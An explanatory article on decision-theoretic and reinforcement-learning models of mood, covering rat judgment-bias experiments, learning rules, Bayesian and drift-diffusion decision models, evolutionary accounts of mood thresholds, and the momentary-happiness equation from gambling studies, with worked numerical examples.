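# Mood as reward expectation: decision-theoretic and reinforcement-learning models

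## Mood, ambiguous cues and learning from reward

Computational models of mood treat it as a quantity that a brain could calculate from its history of rewards and punishments. They draw on decision theory, which describes how an agent should choose when it is unsure what an action will bring, and on reinforcement learning, which describes how an agent can learn from experience which situations and actions lead to reward. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the models to explain changes in human mood, including depression. Animal-welfare researchers use them to work out how animals, which cannot report their feelings, are faring. Some models equate mood with an expectation of how much reward and threat the surroundings hold, and others with a running average of how far recent outcomes have exceeded or fallen short of expectations. In both kinds of model, mood should affect choices, and the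 effect should be easiest to see when a cue is ambiguous.

### Mood and emotion

Psychologists usually separate moods from emotions by how long they last and whether they are about anything in particular. Fright at a barking dog is an emotion because it is about the dog and fades soon after the dog has gone. A low mood can last for weeks, and the person may not be able to name a cause. Beedie, Terry and Lane, in *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, counted the distinctions drawn in 65 academic works. Duration was named by 62% of the authors, intentionality (whether the state is directed at an object) by 41% and cause by 31%. Of the 106 non-academics they also asked, 65% named cause and 40% duration. Agreement is wide but not unanimous, and the line blurs in practice. Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, gives the case of an athlete who is irritable from accumulated fatigue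 and then flares up at an official's decision. The irritable mood and the burst of anger are equally intense, but they differ in source and time course.

Grzankowski and Textor, in *Moods*, doubt that anyone can keep up an affective experience for weeks, since people sleep, and they put more weight on the diffuseness of moods than on their duration. Treating a colleague carefully will let you get along tolerably if he is in an angry mood, but it is pointless if he is angry with you. Some philosophers explain this diffuseness by saying that moods are directed at something very general, such as the world or things as a whole. Grzankowski and Textor reply that a person who is furious with people in general, blood boiling and unable to concentrate, still has an emotion, only a widely directed one. They conclude that a mood is a disposition to respond in certain ways to whatever turns up.

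Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*, adopt a dispositional view for a different reason. If mood is a tendency to evaluate things positively or negatively, biologists can study it across species without deciding whether animals feel anything. In the models, then, mood is a lasting affective state that influences many judgments and is not tied to one event, whether or not it is felt. Mendl and Paul (2020), in *Animal affect and decision-making*, write "mood-like" when they discuss animals, to leave the same question open.

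"Affective" describes any state with valence, meaning that it is positive or negative. Moods, emotions and the unpleasantness of pain are all affective. Affective states also differ in arousal, or how energized the individual is. Excitement and contentment are both positive but differ in arousal, as do the negative states of fear and gloom. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, treats the combination of valence and arousal as the common core of moods and emotions. People experience this combination as a mood when they don't attribute it to a cause, and it can begin an emotional episode when they do.

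Animals cannot report how they feel, so researchers need another way to identify valence. Mendl and Paul define a reward as anything an animal will work for, and a punisher as anything it will work to escape or avoid. Rewards and the absence of punishers induce positive affect, while punishers and the absence of rewards induce negative affect. Single events produce short emotion-like states, and their accumulation shifts the longer-lasting mood. The definition is useful for choosing how to put an animal into a presumed good or bad state, but it cannot serve as evidence for the link between reward and valence because it stipulates that link. The part about mood also rests on less data than the part about emotion. It would be better supported if experiments showed that animals work harder for an environment with a better overall ratio of rewards to punishers, rather than for particular good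 things in it, but Mendl and Paul acknowledge that few such data exist.

### The judgment-bias test

Anxious and depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events unfavorably. In 2004 Harding, Paul and Mendl looked for the same tendency in rats, and their design became the model for the judgment-bias test. A subject first learns to respond one way to a cue that predicts a good outcome and another way to a cue that predicts a worse one. The experimenter then presents cues between the two.

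The rats learned to press a lever at one tone to get a 45-milligram food pellet, and to leave it alone at another to avoid 30 seconds of white noise at 70 decibels. Once they could tell the tones apart, the experimenters moved some of them to unpredictable housing, where zero to two unpleasant events happened each day at random times. A rat might find its cage tilted, its bedding damp, a stranger in the cage or its light-dark cycle reversed. Earlier work had linked such treatment to a mild depression-like state. The other rats lived as before. After nine days the experimenters began ten test sessions in which they also played tones of intermediate frequency, followed by neither food nor noise. An "optimistic" response to these tones means only that the rat pressed the lever, as it would for the food tone, and a "pessimistic" response means only that it held back, as it would for the noise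 tone.

Rats from the unpredictable housing were significantly slower to press at the food tone and at the ambiguous tones close to it (p < 0.05). They also tended to press less often, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.1). Analyzing the ambiguous tones alone gave similar results, with p < 0.05 for speed and p = 0.09 for the proportion of presses. The reported statistics correspond to only nine rats. To check for other explanations, the experimenters compared how fast the two groups ate free food, how much sucrose solution they drank, how active they were, how their weight changed and how accurately they responded to the training tones. They found no differences, which makes weaker hunger or general sluggishness less likely, though with so few animals they could easily have missed a real difference.

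The housing made a difference toward the food end of the scale, but the experimenters found no sign that the stressed rats expected the noise more strongly. They suggested a floor effect as one possible reason, because a rat that already presses very little near the noise tone has little room to press less. Neville, Mendl and colleagues (2023), in *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states*, later summarized the experiment as indicating enhanced anticipation of a negative outcome. That claim is stronger than the 2004 data support, and reduced anticipation of food is a safer description. A failure to press is also hard to interpret, because it can happen for many reasons. Harding, Paul and Mendl proposed requiring an active response to each tone, such as a lever press for one and a nose poke for the other.

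In a later, automated version of the task, described by Jones, Neville and colleagues (2018) in *Assessing animal affect*, rats start each trial themselves by putting their noses into a food trough. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, report that macaques, dogs, pigs and people have all taken some form of the test. According to Neville and colleagues, in meta-analyses, responses generally shift in the predicted direction, but results vary substantially between studies. Jones and colleagues describe such tasks as measures of valence, but experimenters record choices and delays, and inferring valence from these requires a theory of how mood affects choice.

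### Learning how much reward to expect

Neville and colleagues introduce the learning side of that theory with a rat that visits a trough whenever a light comes on. It finds sucrose solution there, in an amount that changes over time. The amount on a given visit is the reward. The rat's current estimate of what a visit will bring is its value estimate. The difference between the reward received and the reward expected is the prediction error, which is positive when the visit turns out better than expected and negative when it turns out worse. (In tasks with several steps, the error also includes the change in expected future reward.)

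After each visit the rat moves its estimate some part of the way toward what it has just received. The learning rate, written α and lying between 0 and 1, sets how large a part. Psychologists know this as the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the rat expects 4 units of sucrose, receives 10, and has a learning rate of 0.5. The prediction error is 10 − 4 = 6. Multiplying the error by the learning rate gives 3, so the expectation rises to 7. If the next visit brings 10 again, the error halves to 3 and the expectation rises to 8.5. After enough visits, the rat will expect nearly 10 and its errors will be close to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first visit would have raised the expectation from 4 to only 4.6.

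Whether a high or low learning rate is better depends on how rewards vary. A high rate keeps the estimate up to date when rewards change quickly and systematically. But if the average is stable and single rewards vary at random, a high rate makes the estimate shift in response to noise. A rat that correctly expects 5 on average and happens to receive 10 would raise its estimate to 7.5, even though the average hasn't changed.

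A model also needs a rule for turning value estimates into choices, because animals do not always pick the option with the highest estimate. They make mistakes, and they sometimes try an inferior option to learn about it. Modelers commonly use the softmax function, which for two options A and B gives the probability of choosing A as 1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − B))), where A and B stand for the two value estimates. The number β, called the inverse temperature, controls how closely choices follow the estimates. If two rats have both learned that A is worth 7 and B is worth 5, a rat with β = 1 chooses A about 88% of the time, and a rat with β = 0.1 about 55% of the time.

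### Judging an ambiguous cue

In the judgment-bias test, the rat knows what each training tone leads to but cannot be sure which of them an in-between tone should count as. Bayes' rule describes how to combine what the rat believed beforehand with what it has just heard.

The prior is the probability that the rat gives to an outcome before it hears the tone, such as a 70% chance that the next tone will mean food. The likelihood is the probability of the sound it hears if the tone means food, and the rat also needs the likelihood of that sound if the tone means noise. For each outcome, the rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales the two products so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities, which are what the rat should believe after hearing the tone. The rat's nervous system only has to behave roughly as if it were doing this calculation.

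If one rat has a prior of 0.7 for food and another has a prior of 0.3, a tone exactly halfway between the training tones leaves them at 0.7 and 0.3, because it is equally probable under both meanings. A clear food tone, 99 times as probable if food is coming as if noise is coming, raises them to about 0.996 and 0.977, shrinking the gap from 40 percentage points to about 2. This is why experimenters look for mood in responses to ambiguous cues, and Trimmer and colleagues likewise expect differences in background expectation to show most with novel, indistinct or ambiguous stimuli. The 2004 result fits the idea imperfectly, because the stressed rats were slow to respond to the food tone too. Perhaps the training tones were not very clear to them, since to pass training they only had to do reliably better than 50% correct on each tone. Or perhaps the housing had changed something other than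 belief.

One candidate is how much the outcomes matter to the animal. Decision theory represents this by utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the one who chooses. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and a rational chooser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a rat thinks that pressing a lever will bring food with probability 0.6 and noise with probability 0.4, and that food is worth 2, the noise −2 and holding back 0. Pressing then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, so the rat should press. If the noise is twice as unpleasant, at −4, the expected utility falls to −0.4 and the rat should hold back, although it thinks food is just as likely as before. A pessimistic response therefore need not come from a pessimistic belief. Similarly, when mistaking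 a predator for something harmless can mean death and a needless retreat does little harm, a wild animal should retreat even from things that are probably safe.

Research on mood has tended to split along the same line as reinforcement learning and decision theory, between learning from the past and choosing under uncertainty. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes largely separate strands of work on the causes of mood and on its consequences. A complete model must specify which aspect of past experience mood reflects, such as the amount of reward and punishment or how far outcomes have departed from what the individual expected. It must also specify how mood affects the next choice, whether by changing the probability the individual gives to a good outcome, the value of that outcome, or some other part of the decision.

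## Mood as an expectation of reward and threat

On one view, mood sums up how much reward and danger an individual has recently encountered, and it affects the next choice by changing how likely a good outcome seems before any cue arrives. Mood therefore works as a prior. Mendl, Burman and Paul (2010) proposed a framework of this kind for animals in *An integrative and functional framework for the study of animal emotion*, and Nettle and Bateson (2012) put a similar one into equations in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood*.

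Surroundings tend to stay the same for a while, so an animal that has met many predators lately will probably meet more, and one that has found plenty of food will probably find more. The animal can judge roughly what to expect from a short summary of its past encounters, without remembering each one. This summary should affect its behavior mainly when the current cue is uninformative. Neuroscience News' *Animal Emotions in Scope of Research*, an account of the 2010 review, gives the examples of an animal that becomes anxious because predators regularly threaten it and another whose mood is more positive because it has many opportunities to get what it needs.

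### Why a mood should outlast its causes

Nettle and Bateson ask what an animal gains by having moods. An animal without them could still take fright when attacked and then return to exactly its previous level of caution. They call this a "fixed-emotion architecture". In their account, an animal has one threshold for responding to danger, which is the amount of evidence it needs before it stops what it is doing and defends itself, and another for pursuing rewards. An animal with moods lowers its danger threshold after an attack and keeps it low for some time, and it lowers its reward threshold after a run of successes.

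Whether this helps depends on autocorrelation, or how well conditions at one time predict conditions at a later time. For threats, Nettle and Bateson use a simple formula:

expected threat today = μ + b × (threat yesterday − μ)

Here μ is the long-run average level of threat and b is the autocorrelation. Suppose half of all suspicious events are real threats on average, but yesterday 90% of them were. If b is 0.5, the animal should expect 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 today. If b is 0.1, it should expect 0.54. If b is zero, it should expect 0.5, and yesterday's threats give it no reason to be more cautious today. At the other extreme, when conditions hardly ever change, an animal could settle on one level of caution for life. Moods that persist but also change are therefore most useful when autocorrelation is intermediate.

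Predators and food supplies tend to persist from one day to the next, which helps explain why moods last. It is harder to explain why a mood should spread from one kind of danger to another. Giving captive birds cover, which should make them feel safer from predators, also changes how they respond to signs that their prey is toxic. Nettle and Bateson acknowledge that there is no general reason why the number of predators should predict the number of toxic insects, so by their own argument a bird ought to have a separate mood for each. This is a difficulty because part of what makes something a mood is that it influences many unrelated judgments. They suggest that physical condition may be the link, since a weak or injured animal copes worse with every kind of setback. But this doesn't fit the experiment well, because it isn't obvious how cover would change a bird's physical condition.

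The summary may also need more than one number. Carranza-Pinedo (2024) explains in *Rethinking Core Affect* that Mendl and colleagues distinguish a system for acquiring rewards from a system for avoiding punishment. Expectation of reward is high in high-arousal positive moods and low in low-arousal negative moods, such as depression. Expectation of punishment is high in high-arousal negative moods, such as anxiety, and low in calm positive moods. Nettle and Bateson similarly treat the two thresholds as independent, so an animal can be anxious, depressed, both or neither.

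Some evidence supports treating expectations of reward and punishment separately. In people, loss and humiliation typically trigger depression, while danger triggers anxiety. The 2004 experiment on rats also fits depression better than anxiety, because the effect appeared only toward the food end of the scale. But depression and anxiety very often occur together. Nettle and Bateson again point to physical condition as a possible reason. An animal in poor shape may be less able to survive a missed threat or recover from a failed attempt to get food, so it would react to weaker signs of threat and need stronger signs of food before acting.

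All of this assumes that mood accumulates or averages past rewards and threats. Nettle and Bateson allow that animals may also respond to whether things are getting better or worse, which is closer to the rival view that mood is a running average of prediction errors.

### When to approach

Suppose an animal sees something that may be food or may be dangerous. Approaching food brings a benefit B, approaching danger brings a cost C, and staying away brings nothing. If q is the probability of food once the animal has seen the cue, then:

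expected value of approaching = q × B − (1 − q) × C

This is above zero when q / (1 − q), the odds of food, is greater than C / B. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1.

Bayes' rule is especially simple when written in odds. The odds after seeing the cue are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the cue is if there is food, divided by how probable it is if there is danger. Putting the two steps together gives the rule for approaching:

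approach if prior odds of food × likelihood ratio > cost ÷ benefit

If approaching gains an animal 1 when the outcome is good and loses it 3 when the outcome is bad, the animal needs odds of a good outcome better than 3 to 1. A fully ambiguous cue has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the prior odds unchanged. An animal with a prior of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 and should approach, since the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. An animal with a prior of 0.7 has odds of about 2.3 to 1 and should withdraw, since the expected value of approaching is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

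If the cue is 50 times as probable with food as with danger, the odds of food rise to 200 to 1 for one animal and about 117 to 1 for the other, and both approach. If the cue is 50 times as probable with danger, the odds fall to 0.08 and about 0.05, and both withdraw. The two animals behave differently only when the likelihood ratio is between 0.75 and about 1.29. An experimenter would therefore miss a modest difference in mood unless some of the cues fell in that narrow range. With priors of 0.9 and 0.3, the range would widen to about 0.33 to 7.

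An animal's criterion is the point on the cue scale where it switches from one response to the other. A more hopeful prior moves the criterion so that the animal accepts weaker evidence of food, but a change in costs can move it by the same amount. An animal with a prior of 0.7 and a cost of 1.75 will make the same choice at every cue as the animal with a prior of 0.8 and a cost of 3. Experimenters can't distinguish the two by their choices in this one situation, so they have to vary the outcomes as well as the cues to find out which part of the decision mood has changed.

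Nettle and Bateson derive their danger threshold from the same reasoning, with the likelihood ratio turned round so that higher values favor danger:

respond if likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [(w_TN + w_FP) / (w_TP + w_FN)]

In this formula, p is the probability of danger, and each w stands for one of the four possible results. TP is a correct response to danger, TN is correctly ignoring something harmless, FP is a false alarm, and FN is a missed danger. The plus signs make sense only if the two error terms are entered as the sizes of losses. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) gives the more usual version, which subtracts the payoff of the wrong action from the payoff of the right one in each situation.

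With all four terms set to 1, the threshold depends only on p. After the bad day in the earlier example, the animal expects a threat level of 0.7, so its threshold is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. It should defend itself even against something only half as likely to be seen in danger as in safety. After a quiet day with a threat level of 0.1, it expects a level of 0.3, so its threshold is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

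Yesterday's attacks may also have left the animal weaker and less able to survive a danger it misses. Nettle and Bateson represent this by making the loss from a missed danger grow with yesterday's threat level. In the strongest version they plot, the threshold after the bad day falls further, from 0.43 to about 0.36, and the threshold after the quiet day rises from 2.3 to about 2.9. The past therefore affects caution by changing both what the animal should expect and how much a mistake would hurt it. Only the change in expectation is strictly a prior, so their version of mood combines belief with vulnerability to harm.

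### Unequal costs and false alarms

The harms from the two possible mistakes are often far more unequal than 3 to 1. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Fleeing uses 300 kilocalories. If the impala stays and a predator attacks, the average damage is equivalent to 300,000 kilocalories. If fleeing gives complete protection, the impala should flee whenever the probability of a predator is above 300 / 300,000, or 1 in 1,000.

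If it flees 1,000 times from noises exactly at this threshold, it will on average flee from one predator and 999 harmless things. It will have spent 300,000 kilocalories to avoid 300,000 kilocalories of damage, so it breaks even, and it comes out ahead by fleeing from anything more suspicious. (Some of the noises it flees from will be well above the threshold, so false alarms will make up a smaller share of all its flights than 999 in 1,000.)

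In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) compares this to a smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast. People accept such false alarms because an alarm insensitive enough to avoid them might also miss a fire. The principle is that a well-designed system will produce many false alarms when a defense does little harm, danger is uncertain and failing to respond could be catastrophic. Nesse recalls on his website, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, that he could not at first believe his own calculations.

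The approach rule gives the same answer. Staying saves the impala 300 kilocalories if there is no predator, but leaves it 299,700 kilocalories worse off than fleeing if there is one. It should therefore stay only when the odds of safety are better than 999 to 1. An impala that flees at every rustle may still judge accurately how rare lions are.

An animal can follow this principle with a fixed threshold if the probability of danger never changes, but mood becomes useful when it varies. If lions become ten times as common, a noise that used to mean a 1 in 5,000 chance of a lion now means about 1 in 500, and the impala should start running from it.

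Fear seems to make people quicker to see danger but no better at detecting it. Trimmer and colleagues cite studies in which people with a fear of spiders were more likely than others to identify a picture as a spider when it wasn't one, but were no more accurate overall. We would expect this if fear shifts the criterion for identifying a threat without changing perception. We can't tell from this whether the fearful participants thought spiders were more likely or cared more about missing one.

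### Gathering evidence before choosing

So far the animal has received one cue and made one choice, but in practice it can often keep watching. Waiting gives it better information, but it may lose the meal or be killed while it waits. The drift-diffusion model describes this choice as a running tally of evidence. The tally begins at a start point, which can reflect the animal's prior expectations, and new evidence moves it up or down. The drift rate is the tally's average change per unit of time, and it is faster when the evidence is clearer. The animal approaches when the tally reaches an upper threshold and withdraws when it reaches a lower one. The model therefore describes both what the animal chooses and how long it takes.

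The idea comes from a statistical test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. The tally is the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio means adding the logarithm of that ratio to the tally. The full model treats evidence as continuous, but a version with separate steps is easier to follow.

Suppose an animal is watching a distant shape that is either prey or a predator. Each glimpse either doubles or halves the odds of prey. If the shape is prey, two glimpses in three point to prey, and if it is a predator, two in three point to a predator. The animal approaches once the odds of prey reach 16 to 1 and withdraws once they fall to 1 to 4. With a prior of 0.8, it starts at 4 to 1, which is two doublings from approaching and four halvings from withdrawing. With a prior of 0.5, it starts at even odds, which is four doublings from approaching and two halvings from withdrawing.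 Working out the probabilities gives:

| | Prior 0.8 | Prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approaching prey | 95% | 76% |
| Chance of approaching a predator | 24% | 5% |
| Chance of approaching if glimpses point each way equally often | 67% | 33% |
| Average number of glimpses before a decision about prey | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Average number of glimpses before a decision about a predator | 7.7 | 5.1 |

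The gap between the two animals is widest when the evidence is ambiguous, because the drift rate is then zero and the outcome depends only on where the tally started and on chance. The more hopeful animal also decides faster when the shape is prey and more slowly when it is a predator.

This gives experimenters a reason to measure delays as well as choices. The stressed rats in 2004 may have responded slowly because their tally started further from the threshold for pressing, or because they paid less attention to the tones and so had a lower drift rate. Harding, Paul and Mendl did not fit a model with these parameters to their data, so the delay alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

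The evidence for the drift-diffusion model comes mostly from research on perception. Trimmer and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys judged which way a noisy pattern was moving. Neurons associated with the correct answer gradually fired faster, and the monkeys responded when this activity reached a threshold. The model also fits the spread of human reaction times very well. These findings make it a plausible description of simple choices, but they don't concern mood. The model is also appealing because no other procedure achieves a better trade-off between speed and accuracy when evidence arrives steadily with normally distributed noise and the thresholds are set correctly.

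### From thresholds to valence and arousal

Trimmer and colleagues propose that mood puts the thresholds in the right place. In their model, an unfamiliar animal appears and is a predator with probability p and otherwise prey. The one watching it has a reproductive value V, which represents how successfully it can expect to reproduce in the future. After it has chosen, its value is:

| | The other animal is prey | The other animal is a predator |
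|---|---|---|
| Decides to approach | V + C(T) | 0 |
| Decides to avoid | V | S(T) × V |

T is the time it takes to decide. C(T) is the value of catching the prey, equal to c × e^(−λT), where c is the prey's size and λ is its speed. Approaching a predator is always fatal, and S(T) is the chance of surviving by escaping, equal to e^(−θT), where θ is the predator's speed. If both speeds are 0.1, taking five units of time to decide reduces the value of a meal worth 1 to about 0.61 and the chance of escape to about 61%.

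If the animal decides at once, the model reduces to the approach rule. Avoiding leaves it with V for certain, while approaching leaves it with V + c if the other animal is prey and nothing if it is a predator. It should approach when the odds of prey are greater than V / c. The benefit is the meal, c, and the cost is the value of the animal's remaining life, V. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 3, the animal's remaining life is therefore worth three meals.

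An animal that can wait needs to know how much evidence to collect before approaching and how much before avoiding. Trimmer and colleagues calculate the pair of thresholds that gives the highest expected payoff. Moving the start point up has the same effect as moving both thresholds down, so they keep the start point at zero and let the prior affect the distance to each threshold.

As predators become more likely, the avoidance threshold moves closer, until the animal flees without waiting for any evidence. When predators are very unlikely, it approaches immediately. In between, it does better to look first, and this range is wider when other animals are slow, because it then loses less by looking.

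They then convert the two distances into a mood:

approach score = 2 / (1 + distance to approach threshold) − 1

avoidance score = 2 / (1 + distance to avoidance threshold) − 1

valence = (approach score − avoidance score) / √2

arousal = (approach score + avoidance score) / √2

A score is 1 when the threshold is at the starting point and falls toward −1 as the threshold moves away. (The paper gives the range as 0 to 1, but the formulas produce negative scores for distances greater than 1.) Suppose the approach threshold is 1 unit away and the avoidance threshold is 3 units away. The scores are 0 and −0.5, so valence is about +0.35 and arousal about −0.35. Swapping the distances changes valence to about −0.35 and leaves arousal unchanged. If both thresholds are only 0.5 units away, valence is zero and arousal rises to about 0.47. Valence therefore measures which action the animal is more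 inclined to take, and arousal measures how little evidence it needs before taking either.

Five factors affect the best choice in this model: the probability of a predator, the speeds of predators and prey, the size of the prey and the value of the animal's own life. Two numbers, valence and arousal, are enough to represent their combined effect because a drift-diffusion process with two options has only two thresholds. The factors can affect the decision only by changing the distance from the starting point to one or both thresholds, and each pair of distances corresponds to exactly one combination of valence and arousal. A slight risk of predators when the animal has a lot to lose can therefore produce the same mood as a greater risk when it has less to lose, and the part of the brain that makes the split-second choice wouldn't need to distinguish between them.

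This neat result follows almost directly from the choice of model. Any other pair of numbers that let one recover the two thresholds would work equally well, including the two distances themselves. The mathematics shows that valence and arousal could carry the necessary information, but not whether they actually do so in people's or animals' moods. Trimmer and colleagues say that they are not claiming the brain represents emotions on these two axes, and that the resemblance between their model and felt moods might be superficial.

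Two numbers may also be too few for more complex problems. The animal in the model can't ignore a newcomer that is neither food nor a threat. Fear and anger are both negative, high-arousal states but lead to very different behavior, so Trimmer and colleagues expect that a model of social situations would need at least one more dimension to separate them. An animal may also need to be physically ready to flee but not to chase, which a single level of arousal can't represent.

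### The starving animal

An animal close to starvation has a low reproductive value because it may well die before it can breed. It therefore loses less if a predator kills it, so it should be more willing to approach. Because the model equates willingness to approach with positive valence, Trimmer and colleagues reach the odd conclusion that a starving animal should be in a more positive state than a well-fed animal in the same situation.

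Under the approach rule, for example, an animal with a prior of 0.7 that prey is ahead and a life worth 3 meals should stay away from a fully ambiguous shape, because the odds of prey are only 2.3 to 1 and it needs better than 3 to 1. If hunger reduces the value of its life to 2 meals, it needs only better than 2 to 1 and should approach, even though it is no more confident of finding prey.

Trimmer and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive but reply that in nature hunger rarely occurs in isolation. An animal doesn't know in advance how dangerous its surroundings are, and it may have become hungry because it spent so much time avoiding predators. Its bad experiences will have lowered the value of its life, which makes it bolder, and raised its estimate of the danger, which makes it more cautious. Suppose an animal starts with a prior of 0.8 that an ambiguous shape is prey and a life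 worth 3 meals, and ends up with a life worth 2. If its prior has fallen to 0.7, it should still approach the shape, but if its prior has fallen to 0.6, the odds of prey are only 1.5 to 1 and it should withdraw. Good conditions can also have mixed effects, since an animal in a safe place full of food learns to expect little danger but grows fat enough not to need the next meal.

The reply explains why starving animals might often be in a bad mood. But according to the original result, an animal that becomes hungry without learning anything about danger should still become more positive. Researchers could test this by varying how much animals have eaten while keeping their experience of threats the same. If hungry animals then approached ambiguous cues more often, that would confirm the prediction about behavior, but not the assumption that approaching means feeling better, or at least being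 in a better affective state.

Carranza-Pinedo rejects that step. Animals that take more risks also tend to be more anxious and aggressive, and it would be strange to call those states positive. Some animals approach predators to inspect them, and people with addictions seek out things that no longer give them pleasure. It is possible to want something without liking it, and a hungry animal that risks its life for food may simply want the food very badly. This seems a better response to the case of the starving animal than the appeal to learning. But if readiness to approach can rise while valence falls, then the thresholds in the model describe motivation, and the label "valence" needs independent justification.

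Nettle and Bateson conclude nearly the opposite, that poor condition should make animals more anxious and more depressed. An unnoticed predator is more dangerous to a lame animal than to a healthy one, and a failed hunt does more harm to an animal with little energy to spare. They point out that illness and disability in people are associated with both anxiety and depression, and they expect poverty and social isolation to have similar effects. They also cite an experiment in which starlings without bathing water became more sensitive to other starlings' alarm calls, presumably because their flight feathers were in worse condition, which would have made escape harder.

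The disagreement is partly about what "condition" means. Lameness makes a predator more dangerous, somewhat as if the predator had become faster, while starvation makes the next meal more important relative to the animal's chances of surviving without it. The starling evidence concerns the ability to escape, so it doesn't count against the prediction that hunger makes animals bolder. The two accounts conflict directly only over lack of energy, where Nettle and Bateson emphasize the harm from a failed attempt to get food and Trimmer and colleagues emphasize how little a starving animal has to lose. In the 2013 model, an animal that chooses to approach prey always gains something from it, so a failed hunt can't be ruinous.

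### When danger lasts

Nettle and Bateson argue that yesterday's predators are a reason for caution today because danger persists. But if danger persists, today's predators will still be there tomorrow, and an animal that flees now will have to feed among them later, when it is hungrier. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues worked out what happens when an animal has to make the same decision repeatedly.

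The animal in their model uses one unit of energy at each step and gains two if it feeds. It dies if it feeds while a predator is present or if its energy reaches zero, and it reproduces if it reaches ten units. At each step it receives a noisy signal of danger and decides whether to feed or flee. The researchers calculated how strong the signal should be before the animal flees, for each level of energy reserves and for different probabilities that a predator is present.

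When predators were more common, the animal should have waited for a stronger signal before fleeing, which is the reverse of the usual result. Take an animal with five units of energy and a 10% chance of a predator at each step. Its chance of eventually reproducing is 0.9043 if it feeds safely and 0.8555 if it flees. A needless escape therefore lowers that chance by about 0.05, while feeding in front of a predator reduces it from 0.8555 to zero. By the standard formula, the animal should flee from any signal with a likelihood ratio for danger above about 0.51. If the chance of a predator doubled to 20% and the payoffs stayed the same, the threshold would drop to about 0.23 and the animal would become more cautious. But a more dangerous world also reduces the animal's future prospects and makes it harder to recover lost energy, and with these effects included, the animal should become bolder.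 Low reserves also made it bolder, in line with the earlier result about starvation.

The usual prediction, that more danger calls for more caution, still holds in some conditions. If the current danger is likely to pass soon, an animal should flee and feed later. If the animal may also die at any time from causes it can't control, such as disease, it should become more cautious as predators go from rare to fairly common, and bolder again when they become very common. If fleeing didn't use up reserves, more danger would always call for more caution.

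None of this gives the animal a reason to expect less danger. It can have an accurate and very pessimistic prior and still respond to an ambiguous cue as if it were safe, because treating every such cue as a threat would leave it worse off. Similarly, an animal in a rich environment loses little by skipping a meal, so it should be less inclined to take risks for one. There is some evidence that animals behave this way. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had been living with a high level of risk responded less strongly to alarm cues.

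An "optimistic" response could therefore come from an animal that has learned to expect bad outcomes, at least if being cautious leaves it short of food. Laboratory animals that receive enough food however they respond do not face that pressure, so the simple approach rule may suit them better than it suits wild animals.

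## Mood as a running average of prediction errors

If mood is an expectation of reward, an animal with plenty of food should stay in a good mood for as long as the food lasts. If mood is a running average of recent prediction errors, the good mood will fade, because the animal gets used to the food and stops doing better than it expected. Eldar and colleagues, who call this average the momentum of reward, update it in the same way as an ordinary expectation, but with the prediction error in place of the reward:

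new mood = old mood + η × (prediction error − old mood)

The number η is a learning rate for mood. The rat in the earlier example expects 4 units of sucrose, finds 10 on every visit and has a learning rate of 0.5 for its expectation. Suppose its mood starts at zero and η is 0.4.

| Visit | Prediction error | Expectation afterwards | Mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.5 | 2.64 |
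| 3 | 1.5 | 9.25 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 9.81 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 0.12 |

Mood peaks at the second visit, while the expectation is still rising, and has almost returned to zero by the tenth. If the amount then fell to 8 units, the rat's mood would turn negative, even though 8 is twice what it expected at the start. People seem to adapt to lasting changes in their circumstances in much the same way, a pattern psychologists call the hedonic treadmill.

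### The happiness equation

The best-known evidence comes from a gambling task. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had people choose repeatedly between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. Every two or three trials they asked, "How happy are you at this moment?" They then fitted this equation to each person's answers:

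happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ × Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ × Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ × Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Here t is the current trial, and each Σ adds up the trials j from the first to the current one. The terms are:

- CR, the certain reward, is the amount the person received by choosing the safe option. It is zero on trials where the person gambled.
- EV, the expected value, is the average of the two possible results of a gamble the person chose. It is zero if the person took the safe option.
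- RPE, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. It too is zero on safe trials.
- γ, the forgetting factor, lies between 0 and 1. An event has its full effect on the current trial, γ times that effect one trial later, γ² times after two trials, and so on.
- w₀ is a constant, the person's baseline happiness. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ convert money into points of happiness.

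Suppose a gamble pays 0 or 6 with equal probability, so its expected value is 3. If the person wins 6, the prediction error is also 3. With invented weights of 4 for expected value and 7 for prediction errors, the win immediately adds 4 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 33 points of happiness. With a forgetting factor of 0.6, its contribution four trials later is 33 × 0.6⁴, or about 4 points. If the gamble had paid nothing, the prediction error would have been −3, and happiness would have changed immediately by 4 × 3 − 7 × 3 = −9 points.

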